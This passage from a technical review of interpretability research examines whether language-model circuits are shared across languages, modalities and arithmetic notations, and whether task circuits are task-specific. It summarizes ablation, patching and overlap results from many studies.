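Overlap near chance could mean that each language has its own heads, or that the leftover heads hardly matter and their ranking is mostly noise. The researchers kept only heads whose ablation lowered the model's performance at least slightly, but about half of all irrelevant heads would pass that filter by chance. Ablating a whole pool had a substantial effect, so the pools do contain useful heads. But to show that a pool is specific to Korean, the researchers would have to find that ablating it harms Korean more than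 the other languages.

The evidence for the common pool is stronger. Ablating it harmed performance 39 to 89 times as much as ablating random heads. Strengthening its output corrected up to 51.7% of the wrong answers that a model gave in another language to questions it had answered correctly in English. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) similarly finds that the most important heads for translation are largely the same across language pairs.

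There is also a longer line of research on language-specific neurons. As *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) recounts, Tang and colleagues found neurons in 2024 that are active mainly in one language, and reported that switching them off harmed that language. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B and compared these neurons with ones that they chose by their contribution to the model's output. They then gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages:

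| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activity | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by contribution | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese, chosen by contribution | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Switching off the neurons that were most active in Vietnamese did not harm performance in Vietnamese. Switching off neurons chosen by their contribution had a much larger effect on Vietnamese, but it also lowered the English score by over 10 points. Le and Li call such neurons selective but not exclusive. Even "selective" seems too strong for the "Chinese" neurons, since switching them off harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese.

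Better selection methods may find more specific neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of each neuron's activations across languages. Intervening on the neurons it selected harmed performance in the target language up to 4.9 times as much per neuron as with other methods, while largely preserving performance in other languages. Some parts of a model therefore seem to serve particular languages, but these experiments concern general ability in a language and don't show that any one task has a separate circuit for that language.

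Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The languages used many of the same heads, but the signals those heads received were often language-specific. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names in the prompt, then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. Circuit distance had a correlation of 0.83 with grammatical distance and 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. These figures are very uncertain because four languages give only six pairs, but Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar relationship for neurons involved in grammar.

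IOI requires the same choice between two names in all four languages, so the operation can't explain why Spanish is closer to Portuguese than to English. The operation seems to predict which heads a model uses better than it predicts the signals that reach them. Those signals also depend on sentence structure, which tends to be similar in related languages.

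## Does the same task use the same circuit for text, images and different notations?

Replacing a list of objects with a picture of them changes a prompt more than translating it does, because the objects' names no longer appear. Writing "44 + 22" as "forty-four plus twenty-two" is a smaller change. The right answer stays the same in each case, so a model could use one circuit for both versions. The evidence suggests that it often does so for the last steps of a task, but much less for the first steps, which process the input.

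### Matching tasks in text and images

Vision-language models accept both text and images. Usually, an image encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and an adapter maps these vectors into the space a language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the text tokens, so researchers can look for text and image circuits in the same network.

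Nikankin and colleagues, who introduced the normalized IoU, did this in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They made matching text and image versions of five tasks:

- counting the objects of one kind
- solving a calculation with two numbers
- naming the color of an object from its place in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, such as an athlete's sport
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

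Their circuits consist of attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions in the prompt, so one head active at two positions counts as two components. For each version of each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. These circuits contained on average 7% of all components for text and 15% for images, which take up more positions.

They then divided each circuit into three parts according to position. The data part covers the image or the text that describes the same content, the query part covers the question, and the generation part covers the last token, where the model produces its answer. For counting trees, the results look like this (the overlaps are averages over all tasks and models):

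| Part | Text version | Image version | Normalized IoU | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | "tree cup ball tree" | A picture of these objects | About 0 | No better than random components |
| Query | "How many trees are there?" | The same question | 12% | Little loss |
| Generation | The last token | The last token | 38% | Little loss |

Words have no exact counterparts among image patches, so for the data part, Nikankin and colleagues ignored positions and compared only which heads and neurons appeared in each circuit. The overlap was still close to zero. The low overlap in the query part is more surprising, because the question is nearly the same in both versions.

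### Exchanging parts of the circuits

The last column of the table comes from an experiment on whether different components can do the same job. For the query part, it works like this:

1. Take the image circuit and replace its query part with the query part of the text circuit.
2. Measure the faithfulness of this mixed circuit on image prompts.
3. Repeat the exchange in the other direction on text prompts, and average the two results.
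4. Rescale the average so that 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuits and 0 is the result of putting in the same number of random components.

The last step matters because a part that contributes little could be replaced with anything. The exchanged query and generation parts did far better than random components, so they must supply something the task needs.

This resembles the toy circuits for "are" and "were", which followed the same steps with different components. But the exchanged components compute their outputs from the new prompt, with no activations copied from the other prompt. The text circuit's query part can therefore process a question about an image by itself, so it is odd to call it a text mechanism. The model may have a large group of redundant components that work for both kinds of input, and the search may rank different ones highest each time.

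The study doesn't measure how much circuits for the same task overlap within one modality, but Rai and colleagues' text-only results allow a rough comparison. Their circuits for variants of a single task had an average IoU between 0.30 and 0.66. They compared edges regardless of position, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the study's, but its 38% overlap in the generation part doesn't look unusually low next to them.

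The failure of the data exchange is harder to interpret. It shows that neither data part can replace the other as a whole. Nikankin and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the two parts have completely different functions, but one missing component can ruin a circuit, and the exchange also discarded the information about where in the data each component was active.

### Back-patching

The models answered the text version more accurately in 13 of the 15 model-task combinations, all except counting and color ordering in Pixtral-12B. Because only the data parts couldn't be exchanged, Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the lower accuracy on images came from how the models process the image itself.

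They found that the activations at image positions become more similar to those of the matching text in later layers. By then, later positions in the prompt have already received much of the image information they use. If this delay causes errors, making the late activations available earlier should reduce those errors. Back-patching tests this in two runs. The first run saves the activations at all image positions from a later layer, or from three or five neighboring ones. The second run replaces the activations of earlier layers with the saved ones and then continues as usual.

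Accuracy on image prompts rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on factual recall in Qwen2-VL-7B to 17.8 on sentiment in Pixtral-12B. On 3,000 prompts from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. Repeating the patch several times usually lowered accuracy again.

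The improvement could have come from the extra computation, since back-patching sends the image through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched text prompts, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. But the models already answered up to 99% of the text prompts correctly, so they had little room to improve, which weakens the control. The researchers also tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the best one for each task and model, so some of the 4.6-point improvement may come from selecting combinations that did well by chance.

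### Recognizing the image too late

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) reach a similar diagnosis for factual recall in *Too Late to Recall*, but find back-patching less useful. They tested 14 vision-language models on questions such as which country a pictured glacier is in, using only images whose subject the model had identified correctly. Eleven of the models answered less accurately from images than they, or the language models they were built from, did when given the subject's name in text.

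In text-only models, attribution patching identified two sites, the early layers at the tokens that name the subject and the middle and late layers at the last token. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used both sites for images, and their accuracy was only slightly lower than with names. Three models from the LLaVA family, which had much less training on images, used only the second site. In one of them, accuracy fell from 30% with names to 19% with images. Simple classifiers could identify the subject of an image from the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, but in the LLaVA models they did well only from the middle layers on.

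To test whether the LLaVA models were missing the early step, Venhoff and colleagues used questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its text-only parent got right. They copied the parent's early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA model, at the position where a gradient estimate predicted the largest benefit. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to a random position and 13% with back-patching. The random position is a demanding baseline because it still gives the model useful information from the parent. However, back-patching can fail even in models that do recognize the image too late, perhaps because the early layers can't use their late activations in that form.

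Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap between the data parts of Gemma-3-12B's circuits for text and images, while Venhoff and colleagues found the same two sites for both. These results seem to conflict, most likely because Venhoff and colleagues scored whole attention and MLP blocks, while Nikankin and colleagues scored single heads and neurons. Gemma can look up the fact in the same layers for text and images and still use different neurons within them.

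### Does training on images from the start lead to shared circuits?

Gemma-3's language model was trained on images from the start, whereas Qwen2-VL started from an already trained text model. Gemma-3's text and image circuits did not overlap much more than Qwen2-VL's in the data part, so early exposure to images isn't enough to make a model use the same components for text and images.

Some mechanisms carry over between modalities. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on artificial examples, each made up of a label and two vectors, one for each modality. The model had to label a new pair of vectors by finding a matching example earlier in the prompt. When the researchers trained it on one modality first, it learned an induction circuit, and adding the second modality mainly sharpened the induction head that finds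 the match. Disabling this head lowered accuracy from 97% to 6%.

When Huang and colleagues trained on both modalities from the start, the diversity of the second modality's data became more important than that of the first. They think this happened because the second vector always came right before the label. Which modality a shared circuit forms around may therefore depend on the order of training and the layout of the examples.

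They found the same kind of inheritance in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Seven of its ten strongest induction heads were among the top 20 in its text-only parent, and the same was true of the heads that attend to the previous token. Disabling the top five heads of each type lowered accuracy on a task with image examples from 74% to 56% (guessing gives 50%), but the test used only 50 questions. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also reports a large overlap between the neurons active on reasoning tasks in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in a related text-only math model, but activity alone doesn't show that the neurons affect the answers.

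The evidence is mixed for retrieval heads, which find the relevant part of a long prompt. In *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), the highest-ranked heads for text and for images were mostly different. As the lists of heads got longer, their overlap (IoU) rose from 0.143 to 0.379 with one scoring method but fell from 0.333 to 0.212 with the other. Longer lists overlap more by chance, so the rise alone is weak evidence of sharing. In all four models, the heads for images began in deeper layers than those for text, which fits the finding that image tokens take longer to become useful.

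### Speech

Speech is closer to text than a picture is, since a recording can contain exactly the same sentence. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, repeated the exchange experiment with spoken and written statements in two audio models:

| Part | Normalized IoU in Qwen2-Audio | Normalized IoU in Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0.01 | Above 0.40 |
| Query | 0.54–0.68 (both models) | 0.54–0.68 (both models) |
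| Generation | 0.66–0.89 (both models) | 0.66–0.89 (both models) |

The query and generation parts overlapped far more than they did for images, and again, swapping them did little harm. Swapping the data parts lowered performance to about chance, even in Ultravox, where those parts shared many components.

Cho and colleagues also gave the models a recording and a text that contradicted each other. The models usually followed the text. Back-patching the audio raised the share of answers that matched the recording from 35% to 46%, so the models had evidently kept information from the recording that they weren't using.

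### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Two notations for the same problem are both text, so a model may never have needed separate components for them. Changing the notation can still greatly affect accuracy. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better on arithmetic problems written in words when it uses its circuit for digits. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

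Models get many of the worded problems wrong, so searching for the circuit that produces the *right* answer would be misleading. The researchers used the models' own answers instead:

1. Give the model a problem such as "44 + 22 =" and the same problem with the signs flipped, "44 − 22 =", and record both answers, right or wrong.
2. Use attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last position makes the model prefer the first answer to the second.
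3. Average the scores over all problems in one format and keep the top 1% of neurons.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the digit circuit | Correlation between IoU and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Even the Italian circuit overlapped with the digit circuit much more than the 0.005 expected by chance. Models whose English circuit was more similar to their digit circuit tended to be more accurate in English.

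This pattern doesn't show that sharing makes models accurate. The median model gets over 90% of the Italian problems wrong, so its "Italian circuit" is mostly a circuit for producing wrong answers. That circuit would probably differ from the digit circuit even if the model used the digit circuit for every Italian problem it got right.

The results for individual problems are more convincing. For each worded problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit and called the total the problem's loading. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. A low loading predicted failure more reliably than a high loading predicted success. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low, and it was higher when the loading was high, but the model still often failed.

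Real patching gave similar results. The effect of patching the digit circuit correlated positively with accuracy in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and more strongly than the effect of patching random neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers built a sample of problems in each format where the model answered exactly 80% correctly. On these samples, the circuit from any format predicted which problems the model would solve in any other. This makes it unlikely that the predictions work only because digits are easy, but it doesn't explain the differences in overlap between the formats.

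The model's own uncertainty about the next token is a strong alternative to loading for predicting errors in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading and uncertainty explained about the same share of the variation in correctness for English (11.0% and 11.9%), but uncertainty explained much more for Spanish (20.4%, compared with 5.3% for loading).

Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for computing in digits and in words were almost interchangeable. This is compatible with the other study's IoU of 0.145, because a few shared components can have most of the effect and the models in the two studies did different problems.

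### Arithmetic in symbols, code and stories

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) avoids the problem of wrong answers by searching for circuits only on prompts that the model answers correctly. It compares arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and short word problems in three Llama 3 models. Accuracy again depended on the format, with Llama-3-8B solving 97% of the multiplications as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

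For each format, the researchers ranked the late-layer MLP neurons at the last position, first with attribution patching and then with real patching, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. When they replaced the other late neurons' activations with averages, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction. They left attention heads and earlier layers intact, so this tests only the late MLP blocks, not a whole circuit. Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced performance, while removing random ones had little effect.

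Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction and 80–85% for multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failed run used the same circuit in a different state.

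That goes beyond the evidence, because the neurons they copied are in the second half of the model, where the successful run has largely computed the answer. Copying them may just give the failed run an answer that was already computed. The experiment shows that the neurons represent answers in a way that works across formats, but the failed run could have gone wrong earlier, in a different circuit.

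Their labels for the neurons' functions also suggest that the sharing is partial. A neuron might respond to results in a certain range, for example, or to results that end in a certain digit. Between any two formats, the sets of labels for a neuron had an average IoU of 0.75. Only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

Both arithmetic studies examined only the last position, so they don't show whether the model reads "forty-four" with the same components as "44". Text and image circuits overlapped most at the last position, so one would expect different notations to share the most components there too.

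### From symbols to sentences

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests attention heads instead of neurons, on a task that requires the model to weigh evidence. The symbolic version is a long string that contains the letters B and C in different proportions, followed by a prompt for a yes-or-no answer. Neither answer is correct. The researchers measured how the proportion of letters shifted the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and selected eight heads that together strongly influenced this shift.

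In the ordinary-language version, the prompt contains 16 reports about, for instance, whether an item is open or closed, and the model must judge whether one state has more support than the other. Half of the reports use negation ("not closed"), and each state's name appears equally often, so the model can't succeed by counting words. Pythia-410M got 77% of these questions right. Ablating the eight heads from the symbolic version lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating eight random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads selected on the reports lowered it by 15.2. In later tests with new reports, accuracy fell by 7.4 points in the same model, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

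The selected heads evidently matter for both versions, but both also require a "yes" or "no" answer. The researchers intervened only at the last position, so the heads could be weighing the evidence or just turning a result computed elsewhere into "yes" or "no". The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which.

The study's tests with other answer words gave mixed results. Heads selected with the arbitrary answers "various" and "successful" also removed 77% of the effect on "yes" and "no", so they aren't tied to one pair of words. But they removed only 38% of the effect on "cat" and "dog". Across 256 pairs of answer words and four ways of ordering the letters, a fixed set of heads met the study's strict criteria for reuse in only 6% of cases. A useful next test would be to have the model answer the questions about reports with "open" or "closed", because heads that only write "yes"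 or "no" should then no longer affect the answer.

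## Are the circuits found for a task specific to that task?

If a circuit explains how a model adds numbers, disabling it should ruin addition and leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. A large overlap between two circuits doesn't show whether this holds, because the shared components could carry out a step common to both tasks, or the model could need them for everything. Li and Subramani designed their study to distinguish these cases. They found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are stable from prompt to prompt but not specific to a task. Circuits of neurons are specific, but few of the neurons recur from one prompt to the next.

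### From single prompts to a task circuit

The study covers six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), IOI, a multiple-choice version of Colored Objects, and the easy and challenge sets of science questions from the ARC test. The five models have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

Researchers usually average each component's score over all prompts and keep the top components, which hides how much the prompts differ. Li and Subramani instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then combined these into a consensus circuit of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

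They measured consistency as

reuse = average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit

If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the consensus circuit, the reuse for that prompt is 21/24, or 88%.

To check that the consensus circuit matters, they zero-ablated it on 200 new prompts and compared the result with that of ablating their control set, a matched random set from outside the circuit:

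necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model's accuracy were 100% when intact, 60% without the control set and 10% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity would be 0.5. They measured specificity with the specificity gap, which is how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's circuit is. They then repeated everything with individual MLP neurons.

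| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

### Why component circuits aren't specific

When circuits were found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost exactly as much as ablating the task's own circuit. High reuse is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes its task. The pretraining history of OLMo-2-1B also supports this conclusion, since reuse was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks, and then declined.

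Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into components found in both and components found in only one, this time using only components that appeared for all 1,000 prompts. Ablating the shared components did the most harm on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components generally harmed other tasks at least about as much as their own. Addition was again the exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. The model therefore seems to have some large components that matter mainly for arithmetic.

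The circuits have low specificity in good part because they include nearly all of the model's MLP blocks. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. Removing nearly every MLP block would destroy almost any ability. Circuits this large must also overlap heavily, because any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 share at least 20, which gives an IoU of at least 0.77.

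The random control can't correct for this, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to match those inside. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, none remain. Some of the necessity of 0.56 may therefore reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in the two Gemma models, so the control can match them exactly, and the necessity is only 0.11 and 0.08. Either those circuits leave out important components, or removing that many random components already causes most of the drop in performance.

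The RelP gap of 5.4 points is also an average of very different results, with gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points in the two Gemma models but between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. The Gemma circuits contain at most half of the model's MLP blocks, while most circuits in the other models contain more than half. This fits the idea that specificity disappears when an ablation removes most of the MLP blocks, although the models differ in other ways too.

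Smaller sets of heads can be much more specific. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zero-ablated the top five heads for GSM8K, a set of math word problems, in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6% on GSM8K and 60.2% on arithmetic, but by only 1.0% on a general score. Mean ablation gave similar results, and ablating five random heads had little effect on most tests. These heads are therefore specific to a family of mathematical tasks rather than to GSM8K alone. Li and Subramani also found that the addition circuit was specific in most models when they kept only the top 1% of components. The lack of specificity found in fairly large circuits with many MLP blocks therefore doesn't rule out specific components.

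### Why neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent

Neuron circuits for different tasks had an intersection over union (IoU) of at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, whose circuits had an IoU of 0.35 to 0.56. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has about 850 neurons and shares an average of 25 with another task's circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 9.

The contrast between neuron and component circuits could come partly from how much of the model is ablated. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 2,242 neurons, about 1% of the total, and ablating it leaves every attention head in place. When Li and Subramani tested larger circuits by keeping the top 30% of neurons on each prompt instead of 10%, the gaps fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. These gaps are still well above those for components, even though some of the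 neuron circuits had become large. The one for multiple-choice colors in Gemma 2 2B, for example, had about 15% of all neurons.

Important neurons can recur across prompts even when the reuse percentage is low. The top 10% of neurons is roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the 10% probably contributes little, so which neurons are in it can change from prompt to prompt without much effect. A reuse of 3.9% still leaves around 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons, and ablating them did substantial harm.

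A stricter cutoff doesn't make the circuits consistent across questions, though. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 1% is about 2,400 neurons, and only 37 of them recur on at least half of the ARC Challenge questions, compared with 763 for multiple-choice colors. The colors prompts all follow one template, while the ARC questions cover different science topics, so they are unlikely to all rely on the same neurons.

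Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, except on IOI, where ablating the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This could be because attention heads do most of the computation for IOI, and a neuron circuit doesn't contain any. A follow-up with sparse features suggests another reason.

### Sparse features behave like neurons

Sparse features might be expected to combine the advantages of both units, because researchers train them to represent one thing each. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using features of the residual stream after every layer:

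| | Components | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 91–100%, depending on the task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task's circuit | About 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

Feature circuits used a tenth as many units as neuron circuits and did about as well, but were only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. The model may represent the same arithmetic information on many prompts but spread it over different neurons each time. Larger dictionaries of features, tested on three tasks, didn't change the overall result.

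For IOI, ablating the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the prompt's template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A consensus circuit keeps only recurring features, so it can leave out the features that produce the answer.

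These experiments may underestimate what features do. Depending on the layer, the features do not capture 6% to 53% of the variance in the residual stream, and the ablations leave that variance in place. The researchers also had features for only one of the five models.

### The MLP backbone

In their 2025 comparison of ten tasks, Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that most of the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another. They call this shared network an "MLP backbone". Its edges extended through the whole model instead of being concentrated in the first layers, which suggests that they do more than the early processing of words.

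They then removed the backbone and compared the circuits again. Each circuit shrank to half its size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. For two circuits of equal size, this means sharing about 20% of their edges before the removal and 18% after. The removed parts were therefore hardly more similar between tasks than the parts that remained.

The network removed as common to all the circuits must have included more than the edges found in every one. Those shared edges can't outnumber the edges in the smallest circuit, for agreement, which has 0.71% of the model's edges. Removing that many from the Colored Objects circuit, which has 3.00%, would not have halved it. The likely explanation is that all the circuits contain the same MLP blocks but mostly connect them through different edges.

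Repeated extractions by Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a rough baseline for the median IoU of 0.11. In Pythia-1.4b, two edge circuits for copying words of the same frequency had an average IoU of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for words of different frequencies. The study used a different search method and smaller models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, if two circuits for the same task have an IoU of about 0.4, then 0.11 should be compared with 0.4 rather than 1, which makes the difference smaller.

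### How one study finds low overlap and another high

Hanna and colleagues found a median IoU of 0.11, while Li and Subramani found an average of 0.56 for component circuits. Both studies used EAP-IG and included Gemma 2 2B. A simplified example shows how both results can hold for the same model.

Suppose the circuits for two tasks contain the same ten MLP blocks, and each has five attention heads of its own. The IoU of their components is 10/20, or 0.5. There are 45 possible edges between the ten blocks. If each circuit uses 15 of them, chosen independently, the circuits will share about five, which gives an IoU of about 0.2 for these edges.

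Removing one circuit makes the model fail at the other task, because it loses the ten blocks that both tasks use. Isolating the same circuit, by corrupting everything outside it, also makes the model fail at the other task, because that task's five heads then carry the wrong information. The circuits look unspecific in the removal test but different in the isolation test, and both results are correct, since the tasks depend on common parts and each also needs parts that the other doesn't.

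Hanna and colleagues prefer isolation because a circuit can pass a removal test even if it contains only one essential piece of the mechanism. However, a circuit can fail an isolation test even if it is missing only one piece.

The two studies differ in several other ways:

| Difference | Hanna and colleagues | Li and Subramani | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Mainly edges | Components and neurons | Yes, within each study |
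| Test of a circuit | Isolate it | Remove it | No, neither study did both across tasks |
| Replacement values | From corrupted prompts | Zero | Partly, with averages |
| Circuit size | Whatever gives a faithfulness of 0.85 | Top 10% on each prompt | Partly, with 1% to 30% |
| Effect measured | Mostly right answer compared with wrong | Log-probability of the right answer | No |
| Tasks | Ten, mostly completing a sentence | Six, half of them multiple-choice | No |

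The choice of unit can only be part of the explanation. Hanna and colleagues repeated their comparison with components, and most pairs of tasks still had a low IoU, even though the circuits now contained about 25% of the model. Sharing MLP blocks raises the IoU less when circuits are large. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, so a circuit with a quarter of its components could contain every MLP block and about 232 heads. If the heads were chosen at random, two such circuits would have an IoU of only about 0.19.

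Both studies found low neuron overlap between circuits, but they define "neuron" differently. Li and Subramani use the term for hidden activations inside the MLP blocks, while Hanna and colleagues use it for the dimensions of each component's output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden activations can be about 100 times smaller than circuits of output dimensions.

Circuit size doesn't resolve the disagreement about components either. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits still overlapped heavily when they kept the top 30%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit of that size shares an average of 139 of its 207 components with another task's circuit. At most 28 of the shared components are MLP blocks, so at least 111 are heads, compared with about 49 if heads were chosen at random.

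Zero ablation can break a model for reasons unrelated to the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that replacing everything outside a circuit with zeros brought their larger models close to chance, which leaves little room for differences to show. But zero ablation isn't what makes component circuits look unspecific. When Li and Subramani used averages from corrupted prompts instead, the component gaps rose only to 1.6 and 6.9 points, and the neuron gaps to 36.1 and 30.7. They didn't test replacement values from each prompt's own corrupted version, which is closer to what Hanna and colleagues did.

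The effect each study measured could be an important untested difference. A component can score well on log-probability by making every possible answer more likely, as it can on target-logit recovery in the study of 29 languages, so Li and Subramani's method could include such components in many circuits. Rerunning one study with the other's measure would be an easy way to test whether this difference matters.

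Similarity between the tasks probably contributes to the overlap too. The two ARC tasks are nearly the same, and with RelP, the circuit for the multiple-choice colors task overlapped strongly with the circuits for both. But Boolean logic and IOI are tasks with little in common, and their circuits were identical in at least one Gemma model, so task similarity can't explain all of the overlap.

### What the shared components might be doing

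In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that 14 MLP blocks and three heads are in all six EAP-IG circuits. Each circuit contains between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. Choosing the same number of blocks at random for each circuit would put only about three in all six, so the large number of MLP blocks in each circuit doesn't fully explain the overlap.

A natural explanation for the overlap is that some components do general work that many tasks need. For instance, MLP blocks might turn tokens into usable representations before any task-specific step can begin. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives another example. In Llama 3 8B, removing the first MLP block's contribution at the first token eliminated the model's attention sinks, which heads use on all kinds of prompts.

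But this function can't explain why attribution methods select the block, because the first token is normally the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Losing it probably doesn't explain most of the damage either, since mean ablation largely preserves the function and still does about as much harm. If the shared blocks are infrastructure, they must also process something that differs between the two prompts.

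The neuron results support a second explanation, that each block does several unrelated things. All the neurons in the study are inside MLP blocks, and circuits that share most of their blocks contain largely different neurons. Sun and colleagues also found limited neuron overlap among the instructions they studied. Both this explanation and the infrastructure explanation can be true, since a block can have some neurons that serve every task and others that serve only one.

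Some of the overlap may also come from errors in attribution, especially for MLP blocks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimated effects of MLP outputs with the effects of real patching on IOI in GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.006 for plain attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. EAP-IG corrects some of the plain method's errors, so it isn't necessarily as unreliable. But RelP also gives a lower average overlap between component circuits, about 0.38. The heavy overlap in Gemma in particular could be partly an artifact. Real patching of the 26 MLP blocks on two unrelated tasks would show whether it is.

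Attribution noise could also make circuits look less consistent than they are. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that EAP-IG circuits change when researchers resample the prompts, and that they change more in larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduced this variation with a modified method that was about as faithful. It also found that different templates for the same task activate different circuits, so better attribution wouldn't remove all of the variation. Both studies concern edges, and nobody seems to have checked how much of the low reuse of neurons is due to attribution noise.

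The remaining possibility is that the tasks really share an algorithm. This is plausible for the two ARC tasks, whose circuits overlap even at the level of neurons. It is much less plausible for addition and ARC. Two of the three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B could still perform a common step. The clearer case is head 18 in layer 15, which puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI. It may be a general-purpose head that fetches whatever the question is about. (The third head is mostly an attention sink.)

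This evidence comes from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, without any intervention, so it doesn't show that the head's output has the same effect each time. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how pairs of heads interact and used the measurements to predict how one head would respond to a change in an earlier one. In Gemma-2-9B, the prediction error was 53.6% lower when the measurements came from the same task condition than when they were averaged over two conditions. In Qwen3-14B, it was only 5.0% lower. Two heads can therefore both belong to the circuits for two tasks but interact differently in each. Counting shared components or ablating the whole circuit would not detect this difference.

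## Is one circuit per task a good way to divide up a language model?

The best argument for studying a model one task at a time is that circuits can support causal predictions. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about how the model completes names to predict how changing four attention heads would affect its answers about colors, and the prediction was correct. They take this as a sign that a fairly small number of general components might explain much of a model's behavior.

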